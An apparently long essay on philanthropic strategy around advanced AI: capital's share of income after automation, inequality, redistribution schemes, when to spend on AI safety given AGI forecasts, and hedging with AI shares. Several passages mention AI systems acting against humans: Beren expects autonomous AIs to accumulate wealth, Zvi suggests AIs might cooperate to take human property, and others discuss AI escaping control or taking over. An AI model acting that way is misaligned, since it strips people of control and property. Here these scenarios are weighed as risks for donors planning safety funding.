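Capital and labour are complements when each is of little use without the other, as with hammers and carpenters. A carpenter gets little use from a third hammer, so as the number of hammers grows, the rent on each one falls and carpenters' wages rise. If 100 hammers rent for $10 a day each but 200 rent for only $4, doubling the stock cuts the owners' total income from $1,000 to $800 a day.

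Capital and labour are substitutes when machines can do the work alone. A robot that can hammer without a carpenter stays useful however few carpenters there are. If 100 robots rent for $10 a day each, and doubling their number lowers the rent to $9, the owners' total daily income rises from $1,000 to $1,800.

Economists measure how easily machines replace workers by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. With σ and technology fixed, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to

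(capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital's share of income starts at 40% and capital per worker grows 100-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 2, capital's share rises to 87%. If σ is 1, it stays at 40%, and if σ is 0.5, it falls below 1%.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, has long been above 1, so that wealth tends to concentrate until a war or a spendthrift heir disperses it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong historically, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. But they expect AI and robots to make Piketty's argument correct in the future. Once machines can build and run other machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits how much capital people can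 use, and capital's share of income can approach 100%.

### Who would own most of the wealth

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as wealth is. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is over 0.9 for shares in public companies, which they expect to gain more value than houses. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

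Inequality would then keep growing if some people saved more than others. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and both earn 20% a year. One spends five percentage points of that return and the other spends one. After a century, the second has about 30 times as much as the first. In the past, faster saving lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which gave people without savings a way to catch up. But after full automation, an heir who spends a fortune can't earn it back by working.

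Patient investors also need to take the right amount of risk. Consider an investment that either doubles or halves each year, with even odds. Its average return is 25% a year, but an investor who puts everything into it is back where they started after one good year and one bad year. An investor who keeps half their wealth in cash, and restores that balance every year, gains 12.5% over the same two years. This split follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel conclude that the world's wealth will go to those who start out richest, save the most, take roughly the amount of risk given by the Kelly rule, and can bind themselves and their heirs to continue.

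Charitable trusts that spend slowly fit this description well. American foundations have to pay out 5% of their assets a year, but one that earned 30% a year would still grow by about 24%.

Poor countries would find it harder to catch up with rich ones. They have grown quickly by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive, but these imports would stop helping once workers were no longer needed. Owning oil or minerals wouldn't make up for the lost growth, because only about 5% of the world's income goes to owners of natural resources. The fund might therefore grow enormously while many of the people it was meant to help had no way to earn a living.

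### Shares that ordinary funds can't buy

Trammell and Patel give two reasons why more AI companies may stay private, out of reach of index funds. First, much of these companies' value lies in secret technology, which outsiders struggle to assess and which loses value when the company reveals it. Second, companies go public to reach more investors, and they would have less reason to do so if a few people owned nearly all the money.

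Suppose private firms hold 19% of corporate capital, as in America today, and grow by 30% a year while public firms grow by 10%. If none of the private firms went public, total corporate capital would grow 4.7-fold in ten years, while a fund of public shares would grow 2.6-fold. The fund would be worth more, but its share of total corporate capital would fall to 55% of its original level.

Trammell sounded less worried in June 2026, when Patel interviewed him with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind. He said that buying a share of the whole economy was already not that hard and would probably get easier. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon.

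### Money that can hire machines

A year before Trammell and Patel's essay, L Rudolf L (2024) argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI would also remove one of the main limits on what money can buy. Today, rich people struggle to hire the most talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to their own projects. Blue Origin, for example, had far more money than SpaceX for most of its history but fell well behind. Anyone with enough computing power could copy an AI researcher as good as a star human scientist.

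For a charitable fund, this could be a benefit of waiting. Coefficient Giving has found that grant-makers are scarce today, but later trustees might be able to rent AI to do their work. They would, however, be competing with other owners of capital who could do the same.

People who live by working would lose their leverage as well as their wages. L Rudolf L points out that modern states have had good reasons to educate their citizens and keep them prosperous, since they need skilled workers and fear strikes. A state where machines do the work has fewer such reasons. Even if it pays everyone a comfortable income, people may have almost no chance of rising from poverty to power, so society could become permanently static. He would rather readers did something ambitious now, while the future order is still open to change, than spend the remaining years getting rich.

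### How far wages would fall

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the capital share but disputes that a rising share must approach 100%. Workers would receive almost nothing only if machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital grew without limit. The first requires an infinite elasticity of substitution (σ), not just a high one. The second requires the return on capital, after wear and obsolescence, to stay above what savers demand however much capital already exists. Otherwise, the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

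A rise in capital's share of income would matter less to the fund than to the people it is meant to help. A fund that owned a fixed fraction of all capital would receive twice its present share of world income if capital's share rose from 40% to 80%, and 2.5 times if it rose to 100%. But if labor's share fell from 60% to 20% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would still more than triple. Workers would be much richer than today, though further behind owners, so an extra dollar would help them less.

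People may also want some things only from other people. In experiments that Imas described to Patel, buyers paid much more for a one-off art print by a human than for one by AI. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot but the price of the AI print didn't change. If people quickly have enough of everything machines make, they may spend most of their income on human doctors, teachers and performers, and wages could remain a large part of the economy.

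Computing gives some support to this view. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, but according to Patel, the share of the economy spent on computing has been shrinking. Trammell gives an example that points the other way. A medieval Mongolian who foresaw automation but not new products might have expected people to run out of uses for horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of other things to buy. Trammell expects the capital share to rise, but he said it could go either way. Owners who always want more capital would save the most, so their tastes might eventually determine what the economy produces.

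### New bottlenecks

A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay objected that "capital" is too broad to be useful, because when labour stops being scarce, value moves to whatever limits production next, such as chip factories, electricity or rare minerals. L Rudolf L replied that chip factories and power stations are capital too. Both points seem right, since owners of capital as a group may gain while those whose capital doesn't limit production lose their position.

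Beren makes a similar argument in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics, so they should have been able to buy the new factories and railways. Within two centuries, industrialists who had often started with little had overtaken them. One reader answered that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another said that most noble families are gone. Even a family that kept its fortune generally lost its political dominance.

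Beren also expects wealth to pass to AI systems that act for themselves, because they will understand the new economy better than human investors do. Suppose AI managers earn 20% a year on people's capital, keep a tenth of the gain and reinvest it at the same rate. Even if the owners never spend anything, their share of the combined wealth falls to about 19% after a century. *Keeping capital is the challenge* adds that capital will keep its value only if reliable information remains available. Trustees who can't check what their AI advisers tell them may not notice that the fund is falling behind the rest of the economy.

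### Whether property and human control survive

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises. He objects to premises they leave unstated: that people survive and remain in control, that people still own most capital, and that the law protects property on any scale. If AIs are allowed to own property, he expects them to end up with most of it because they will invest better. If they are not, they will find it hard to trade, and the property system may stop working. AIs might also cooperate to take what humans own while respecting one another's claims.

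Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, compares asserting a legal title against a superintelligent machine to waving a crayon-marked index card at the sea. Even without AI, governments and conquerors have often seized charitable funds. But Yudkowsky's objection doesn't address what happens if people keep control of AI. In that case, property law might last, because the owners of the machines would have the means and a reason to defend it.

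A commenter on Zvi's post argued that extreme inequality endangers property because people with no stake in the existing order have little reason to respect it. Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might retain some power because they could still do a lot of damage, for example with biological weapons. A reader replied that such weapons threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the reader is right, owners may have less to fear from the poor, who will also be less able to protect themselves against owners.

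### Schemes for sharing the income

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, classify proposals for sharing the gains by how much control over capital they give ordinary people:

- Philanthropy gives them none. Owners make transfers because other owners expect it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.
- Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash. People influence firms only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
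- A sovereign wealth fund owns shares for the public and pays out the dividends. The state then also has a shareholder's vote and still receives its dividends if a company moves abroad.
- Universal basic capital gives people shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- The most extreme version adds kill switches, with which people could shut down particular machines, much as workers can now go on strike.

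Control matters because a government can stop sending cheques to people whose work it doesn't need. Trammell and Ho caution against assuming it will, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who don't work.

For a charitable fund, how governments raise the money matters more than how they hand it out. If a fund earns 20% a year, a yearly tax of 3% of its assets leaves it with less than half of what it would otherwise have after 30 years. Trammell and Patel also consider requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum amount each year, as foundations must. If lawmakers set a much higher minimum for foundations, patient funds would lose most of their advantage.

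Albrecht warns that taxing capital may hurt the workers it is meant to help. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax and the government takes half, they will fund fewer machines until the return before tax rises to 8%. Workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. This does serious harm while most people live on wages, but someone whose wages are close to zero has little to lose and gains from payments funded by the tax.

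Such payments could be cheap. If the world economy grew from $80 trillion a year to 100 times that, 1% of output would pay $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That would take 16 years if their wealth doubled every year.

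### What the money would be for

Saved money may do little good if advanced AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich. A donor raised this worry in *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?*, and someone replied that AI might instead make most workers unemployable and leave wealth with those who already had it.

The table compares four outcomes using made-up numbers. It assumes that the fund grows 1,000-fold if it keeps its claim, and counts the good that one dollar does for others today as 1. The last column is the product of the chance of keeping the claim, the 1,000-fold growth and the good per dollar.

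| Outcome | P(the fund keeps its claim) | Good one more dollar then does | Good per dollar invested now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extinction | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| AI not under human control | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Abundance with secure property | 90% | 0.01 | 9 |
| Abundance with redistribution | 60% | 0.0001 | 0.06 |

The figures for a dollar's value assume η = 2, so a dollar does a hundredth as much good for someone ten times as rich. If property stays secure, cheaper goods and some charity from other owners make the poorest people ten times as rich as they are now. Redistribution makes them 100 times as rich. If humans do not control AI, the survivors might be richer or poorer than this, but the fund will probably have no money to give them.

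If the four outcomes are equally likely, a dollar invested now does on average about 2.3 times as much good as a dollar given today. Almost all of that good comes from the outcome with secure property. If the poorest people become 100 times as rich in that outcome too, the average falls from 2.3 to 0.06. The fund still has 1,000 times as much money, but the donor would have done about 16 times as much good by giving the original sum away today.

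The fund would do far more good if the other owners gave almost nothing. A fund that started with $1 billion and grew 1,000-fold would have $1 trillion. At a 20% return, it could pay $10,000 a year to 20 million people forever. For this to be the best use of the money, people must have lost their wages, governments must refuse to help, and owners with very large fortunes must refuse to give even 1%. All of this could happen, but a donor shouldn't assume that abundance would usually lead to it.

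### Resources and decisions that are still open

Some uses of money don't become less valuable as people get richer. Trammell told Patel that a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could use a vast fortune to create new happy beings. A thousand times as much energy might support a thousand times as many. If each extra dollar still did as much good as a dollar does today, the result for secure property would rise from 9 to 900. A donor who wants to improve existing lives but sees no gain in adding new ones would reject that figure.

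Influence over lasting decisions is the other main exception. People may still have to decide who can claim other solar systems, whether AIs have rights, or whether a constitution can ever be changed. A reply in the discussion of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* recommends planning for scenarios that may last a long time and that one can still affect, because the most is at stake in them. If a rule for settling space will determine whether 10^14 future lives are good or barely worth living, a fund that raises the chance of the better rule by one in a million does as much good as creating 100 million good lives, even if everyone alive at the time is already rich.

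More money doesn't necessarily buy more influence. If a fund grows 1,000-fold and so does everyone else's wealth, it is no better able to outbid them. To gain influence, it has to grow faster than their wealth does. If it does so by 2% a year, its share becomes about seven times as large after a century, but the important decisions may come much sooner. The wealth of private AI companies' owners might also grow faster than the fund during that time.

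Claims on distant resources may be less secure than claims on companies. Zvi doubts that owning or taxing a galaxy would mean much when nothing travels faster than light. The fund's money might therefore do the most good while people on Earth are writing the rules and deciding who may send the first settlers. If they settle those questions during the transition to advanced AI, trustees who wait until it ends will be too late to influence them.

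## When to spend if advanced AI may come soon

A fund can combine investing with reducing existential risk by letting its money grow for some years and then spending it on AI safety. The earlier comparison between giving $100 million now and giving it 50 years later fixed the waiting period in advance, but real trustees can decide again each year. They only need to ask whether a dollar will do more good if they hold it for another year.

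### The one-year test

Waiting a year is better if

(1 + r) × (1 − h) × k > 1

where r is the real return, h is the chance that the opportunity closes during the year, and k is how much good a dollar does next year, if the opportunity is still open, relative to this year.

If r is 5%, k is 1 and h is 2%, a dollar held for a year does as much good on average as $1.03 spent today, so the trustees should wait. If h is 10% instead, the held dollar does only as much good on average as 94.5 cents spent today, so they should spend. The two options are equal when h is about 4.8%, or about 4.2% if in a year the fund itself has a 0.5% chance of failing and humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out for other reasons. The 4.2% figure matches the break-even in the 50-year comparison, where an 88% chance over 50 years is equivalent to about 4.2% a year.

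A research project that takes three years has to start at least three years before advanced AI arrives to be finished in time. But if people keep control of AI and still have important decisions to make, money may remain useful for some time afterwards.

k depends partly on how much other donors spend. If total spending on AI safety rises by half next year, and doubling spending halves the good that one more dollar does (η = 1), then k is 0.67 and the trustees should spend now even if the opportunity is certain to stay open. But k could stay near 1 if new researchers and organisations create good projects as fast as the money arrives.

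Progress in AI could also make safety research much cheaper, which seems to me the best reason to wait when advanced AI looks close. Chen and colleagues' research agents already cost about $4 an hour. Suppose there is an even chance of fast progress over the next year, that fast progress would double the research a dollar buys, and that the opportunity can close only if progress is fast. Waiting is then better unless the chance of closing under fast progress is above about 55%, which corresponds to an overall chance of closing, h, of about 27%. Trustees who wait for this reason are betting that AI will be able to do safety research for a while before it becomes too powerful to correct.

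### Spreading the money over several years

The test gives an all-or-nothing answer because it applies to a single dollar. A large funder also has to allow for diminishing returns, which are a reason to spread the money over several years.

The earlier spending formula still applies, with h as the discount rate, so when η = 1 the funder spends a share h of the fund each year. If h is 10%, a $100 million fund spends $10 million in the first year. The other $90 million grows to $94.5 million, so the fund spends $9.45 million in the second year if the opportunity is still open. If h is 2%, the fund spends $2 million in the first year and 2.9% more each year after that.

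If good projects run out faster, the two plans are more alike. With η = 2, the funder spends 7.4% a year when h is 10% and 3.4% when h is 2%.

These rates apply to all donors' money combined. A donor with $1,000 has too little to affect how much good the next dollar does, so they should give all of it now if the field as a whole is spending too slowly, and save all of it if the field is spending too fast.

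### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of "AGI" differ partly because forecasters have different events in mind. The AI Futures Project, a group that studies the speed of AI progress, has mostly forecast when AI development will be automated. Its "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). All of these dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible.

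In November the group went much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is closer to what "advanced AI" means here.

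Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

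The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expects it by 2047.

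In June 2026, about 1,700 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median date of June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small betting market that copies the criteria of a separate Metaculus question about "general" AI, has an expected date in 2036. The criteria include passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the Metaculus definition both too strict, because it includes robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

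### From a median date to a yearly chance

If the yearly chance of an event is constant and the median date is T years away, then

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/T)

A median four years away gives about 16% a year, and a median 24 years away gives about 3%. The table applies the formula to the published medians, counting from each forecast's date.

| Forecast (2026) | Event | Median | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
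| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | November 2027 | 43% |
| Metaculus, June | Weakly general AI | June 2028 | 29% |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | January 2029 | 25% |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | January 2030 | 18% |
| Superforecasters, April–May | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 3% |
| Experts, April–May | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 3% |

The November estimate of a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 is equivalent to a 31% to 60% chance per year. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century lowers the experts' average to about 2% per year up to 2050.

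With k = 1, a donor who trusts the experts should wait, while one who trusts the November forecast should spend. But the automated-coder figures are not estimates of h, because an AI that replaces programmers doesn't by itself end the chance to do safety research and might make that research cheaper.

The formula also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which forecasters don't believe. At 18% a year, the chance that no automated coder exists by late 2070 would be only about 1 in 8,000, but Lifland's August forecast puts it at 10%. He evidently thinks that if AI doesn't arrive soon, it may take a very long time.

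A donor who is unsure which forecast is right can average the yearly chances. Giving equal weight to 16% and 3% makes h 9.5%, so the donor should spend. A one-in-seven chance that the 16% figure is right still puts h above 4.8%. But each year without advanced AI is evidence for the slower forecast. If the donor starts with equal weights and advanced AI hasn't arrived after 13 years, h falls below 4.8%, and the donor should save whatever is left.

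Some evidence supports giving the earlier dates more weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. In a small example from the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

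Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate what AI can do at work, because test tasks are tidier than real ones. He uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research task that AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from tests, but it doesn't directly contradict the November forecast, which relies heavily on an estimate for Anthropic, a company Naam says has released less detailed data. I would not treat either the 2027 or the 2050 date as settled, but a donor needs only modest confidence in the early dates for the test to favour spending.

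### Two models of how fast to spend

Two formal models cover the whole spending schedule, and their results differ considerably. Cook and Corlouer (2022) conclude in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. In Michael Dickens's model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate does not exceed 5% even when AGI is probably only a decade away.

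Cook and Corlouer imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI safety and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. Whatever the funder doesn't spend earns a return. Both research and influence build up over time, but they also decay. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. In a simplified version with research only, money M and research R change each year by

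change in M = r × M − x

change in R = x^a

where x is the year's spending and a is less than 1. Their guess for a is 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. This is a strong reason to start early, because ten years of steady work achieve far more than spending the same money in a final rush.

The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve. The first research helps little, a middle range helps a lot, and further research then adds little again. The funder maximises

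the sum, over all years, of P(AGI arrives in that year) × P(it goes well, given the work done by then)

with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless. The table gives the resulting average spending rates for 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
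| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Whether a harder safety problem calls for faster or slower spending depends on how soon AGI arrives. If safety is hard and AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all. If AGI is distant, early spending makes little difference, so the funder saves for a larger effort. A poor funder saves more than a rich one, because the rich one can reach the steep part at once.

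If funders learned six months ahead that AGI was coming and could spend 10% of their money in that time, the score they aim to maximise would rise by 36%. Perhaps surprisingly, funders who expect such a warning would do best to spend faster before it arrives than if they expected none.

Getting the timing of spending right matters much less if AGI is far away. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending plan scores 39% higher than spending a steady 4% a year. With a median of 2050 and a hard problem, it scores less than 2% higher.

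Dickens's model is simpler. The funder decides once a decade how much to spend and can turn any sum into research instantly. The funder doesn't know how long AGI will take to arrive or how much research is needed, and both could turn out to be many times the median estimate. If there isn't enough research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If there is, humanity survives and the funder spends the remaining money on good things, with a benefit equal to the logarithm of the sum.

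If the median date for AGI is 2050, the model's recommended spending rate peaks near that date at about 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the recommended rate is zero for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If the median is ten years away, the rate is 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that if AGI hasn't come. As in the example with two forecasts, spending slows because a long wait suggests that AGI will take longer still.

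### Why the two models disagree

The models probably differ mainly because they define success differently. Cook and Corlouer count only whether AGI goes well, so money left over afterwards has no value. The funder in Dickens's model wants to have money left. In an earlier draft of his model, the funder cared only about preventing extinction and spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once.

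Dickens changed the draft because it seemed trivial that a funder with nothing else to buy should spend heavily. In the later version, survival matters only for what the funder's remaining money can then buy, which undervalues it for someone who cares about the far future. If survival also means 10^14 future lives, having a somewhat larger fund at the end hardly matters, and the funder should act almost as the earlier draft recommended. A donor who counts only people alive now, or who expects money to do exceptional good after AGI, has more reason to use the later version.

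The models also make different assumptions about late spending. In Dickens's model, a funder loses nothing by buying a decade's research all at once, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's, spending quickly buys much less research. Neither assumption is quite right today. Building research groups still takes years, but automated researchers might soon let funders buy a great deal of work at short notice.

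### Inputs that are out of date

Cook and Corlouer took their forecasts of when AGI would arrive from Metaculus in October 2022, when the median was 2040. They also estimated that funders in the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, including at least $4 billion for AI safety. Of the total, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

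His fortune also explains most of the 20% yearly growth they assumed. They calculated this from the movement's money growing from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives about 7% a year. Slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate in their model, but in the cases they tried, the rate stayed above what funders were then spending, at most 3% a year.

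That last figure is also out of date. Philanthropists expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, nearly half of the total funds that Cook and Corlouer assumed were available. If the right spending rate is 16% a year, $1.85 billion is the right amount for funders who have set aside about $12 billion for AI safety. If the right rate is 3%, they would need to have set aside about $62 billion. So to conclude that the field spends too little, a donor would need to know both the right rate and how much the other funders hold.

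Some of the model's inputs were guesses. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more. Adding $400 million, or 10%, to the starting money raises the model's score by 0.015, which is roughly 1.5 percentage points on the chance of success. Per dollar, that is more than 3,000 times the effect that Greaves and MacAskill assume. The model is better evidence of whether each input raises or lowers the spending rate than of how much good the spending does.

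### People can't be put in a bank

Nobody can save a year of a researcher's work for 2035, but researchers can spend that year training others, which is a kind of investment.

When a reader asked about labour, Dickens ran his model with labour in place of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the workers it would probably need, that recruiting and training increased their number by 20% a year, and that the median date of AGI was 2050. The best plan in the model was to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050, and then use about 30% of each decade's labour for research. He wasn't sure that he had modelled this correctly, and the advice would be very different if the median date were only a few years away.

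Ord has argued that the best time for work on a danger depends on the type of work. Direct work is often more useful later, because people who start long before the danger arrives can't see clearly what it will look like, and much of what they do may turn out to be irrelevant. But work that sets a field's direction or brings in new people has more effect early, because later work builds on it.

Trustees who intend to spend most of their money later may still need to spend some now. If they expect to fund $100 million of research in 2032, somebody has to train the people who will do or judge that research before then. Automated researchers reduce this need but don't remove it.

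### Is this an unusually influential time?

Trammell's case for patience depends partly on the idea that a more pivotal moment probably lies ahead. MacAskill made a related argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which defines a time as more influential if direct spending does more good then. He argued that because there have been many centuries and may be many more, it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the most influential.

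If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is this one. To raise that estimate to 1 in 10, a donor would need evidence that is about 1,100 times as likely to appear if this century is the most influential as if it isn't.

Ord and others replied that we shouldn't start by treating all centuries alike. Some decisions can be made only once, and an early generation is more likely to face them than a late one. Suppose a decisive technology can't appear before industrialisation and each century afterwards has a 10% chance of producing it. Before we consider any evidence about AI, the third industrial century then has an 8% chance of being the decisive one. I find this reply persuasive, though it works only if the most important decisions are permanent.

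A donor deciding whether to wait has to judge whether a later moment will be good enough to make up for the risk of missing it, not whether this is the most influential century in history. With a 5% return and an h of 16%, money saved for ten years has to do 3.5 times as much good per dollar as it does now, and money saved for a century about 280,000 times as much. With an h of 3%, saving for a century is worthwhile even if each dollar then does only a sixth as much good. The case against a very patient fund therefore depends mostly on the belief that AI is coming soon.

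Ord's reply is a weaker objection to a short delay. If the most influential time is the few years just before advanced AI, and that period hasn't quite begun, trustees could accept his reply and still hold some money back for that period.

### Planning for the case where money helps most

A donor who expects advanced AI soon might still do more good by preparing for it to arrive later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates a scenario's probability from its leverage, meaning how much good someone can do if the scenario happens. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

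If advanced AI arrives in 2027, fewer people will be working on AI safety and the risk that AI takes over is probably higher, so there is more risk to reduce. But there is little time to start organisations or train researchers, and funders may not find enough good ways to spend tens of billions of dollars. If it arrives later, money will have had time to grow, and progress is likely to be slower once AI can do research. Funders might then have longer to pay for research by AI systems that people can still control.

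Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. Two researchers at Forethought separately guessed the chance of a nearly ideal future after humanity avoids a takeover. One put it at 21% for 2027, 27% for 2035 and 14% for 2045. The other gave 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. They rated 2027 lower than 2035 mainly because a handful of people might seize power during very fast progress, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. Both say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

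On these figures, preparing for 2027 has more leverage only if it removes 29% to 54% more risk than preparing for 2035. Forethought thinks this is plausible for experienced people who can start work at once, but not for funders. Funders should therefore concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways should focus on even later scenarios, towards 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then.

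The probabilities a donor gives to each world can still reverse this advice. Suppose a donor gives a 50% chance to the 2027 world and 30% to the 2035 world, and a dollar removes the same amount of risk in both. With the first researcher's figures, a dollar spent for 2027 scores 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105. A dollar that grows at 5% for eight years before being spent for 2035 scores 0.3 × 0.27 × 1.48 = 0.12, so saving is slightly better. If the donor changes the chances to 70% and 20% after reading the November forecast, the scores become 0.147 and 0.08, and spending now is clearly better.

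Forethought notes that the effective altruism movement's resources have grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would favour the later date more than a 5% return does. But much of that growth came from recruiting people and donors, and a donor who wants to share in that growth has to fund recruitment now.

### A fund that can change its mind

Founders Pledge, an organisation through which entrepreneurs commit money to charity, offers both a Patient Philanthropy Fund and a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Donors who want to combine the two stages therefore don't have to set up their own institution.

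For a patient fund that might fund AI safety, the power to pay out early is worth more than a promise to last for centuries. Its trustees could estimate h and k every year and publish the reasons for their decision, so that donors could see whether they were waiting because the test supported waiting or out of habit. They would also need to be able to pay out quickly, because a six-month warning is no use if a large grant takes a year to approve.

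The choice of assets also matters, because if a fund loses half its value when advanced AI is near, it can pay for only half as much safety work.

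## Holding AI shares to pay for AI safety

Shares in the companies building advanced AI should gain value as it approaches, so a donor who owns them should have more to spend on AI safety if AI advances quickly. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, named this strategy mission hedging and built the first formal model of it.

Foundations usually either refuse to own shares in companies they oppose or let their money managers ignore the question. The economist Roth Tran suggests, for example, that a foundation that fights lung cancer might do better to own more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, tobacco companies earn more, and the foundation has more to spend against smoking. If smoking declines, the foundation loses money when it has less need of it.

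Holding AI shares to pay for AI safety works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. The damage may accelerate, as when losing the last of a species' habitat does more harm than losing the first part. Or the charity may remove a fixed proportion of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people if more people smoke.

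Money spent on AI safety research may do more good if AI advances fast. Suppose a research programme removes a hundredth of the risk of catastrophe, however large that risk is. If the risk is 30% when AI advances fast and 10% when it advances slowly, the programme removes 0.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The same money therefore does three times as much good if AI advances fast.

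### An example with two futures

The table uses that three-to-one ratio and treats the two futures as equally likely. The investment figures are invented.

| | AI advances fast | AI advances slowly | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good done by each dollar spent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of $1 invested in AI shares | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.10 |
| Value of $1 invested in an index fund | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |

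A dollar in AI shares does 0.5 × 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 3.1 units of good on average. A dollar in the index fund does 0.5 × 1.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 2.4 units. AI shares do more good even though they earn less on average, because they pay out more when money is more useful.

Roth Tran's model separates these two effects. The gain from moving a dollar out of the index fund and into AI shares is

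Cov(u, d) + E[u] × E[d]

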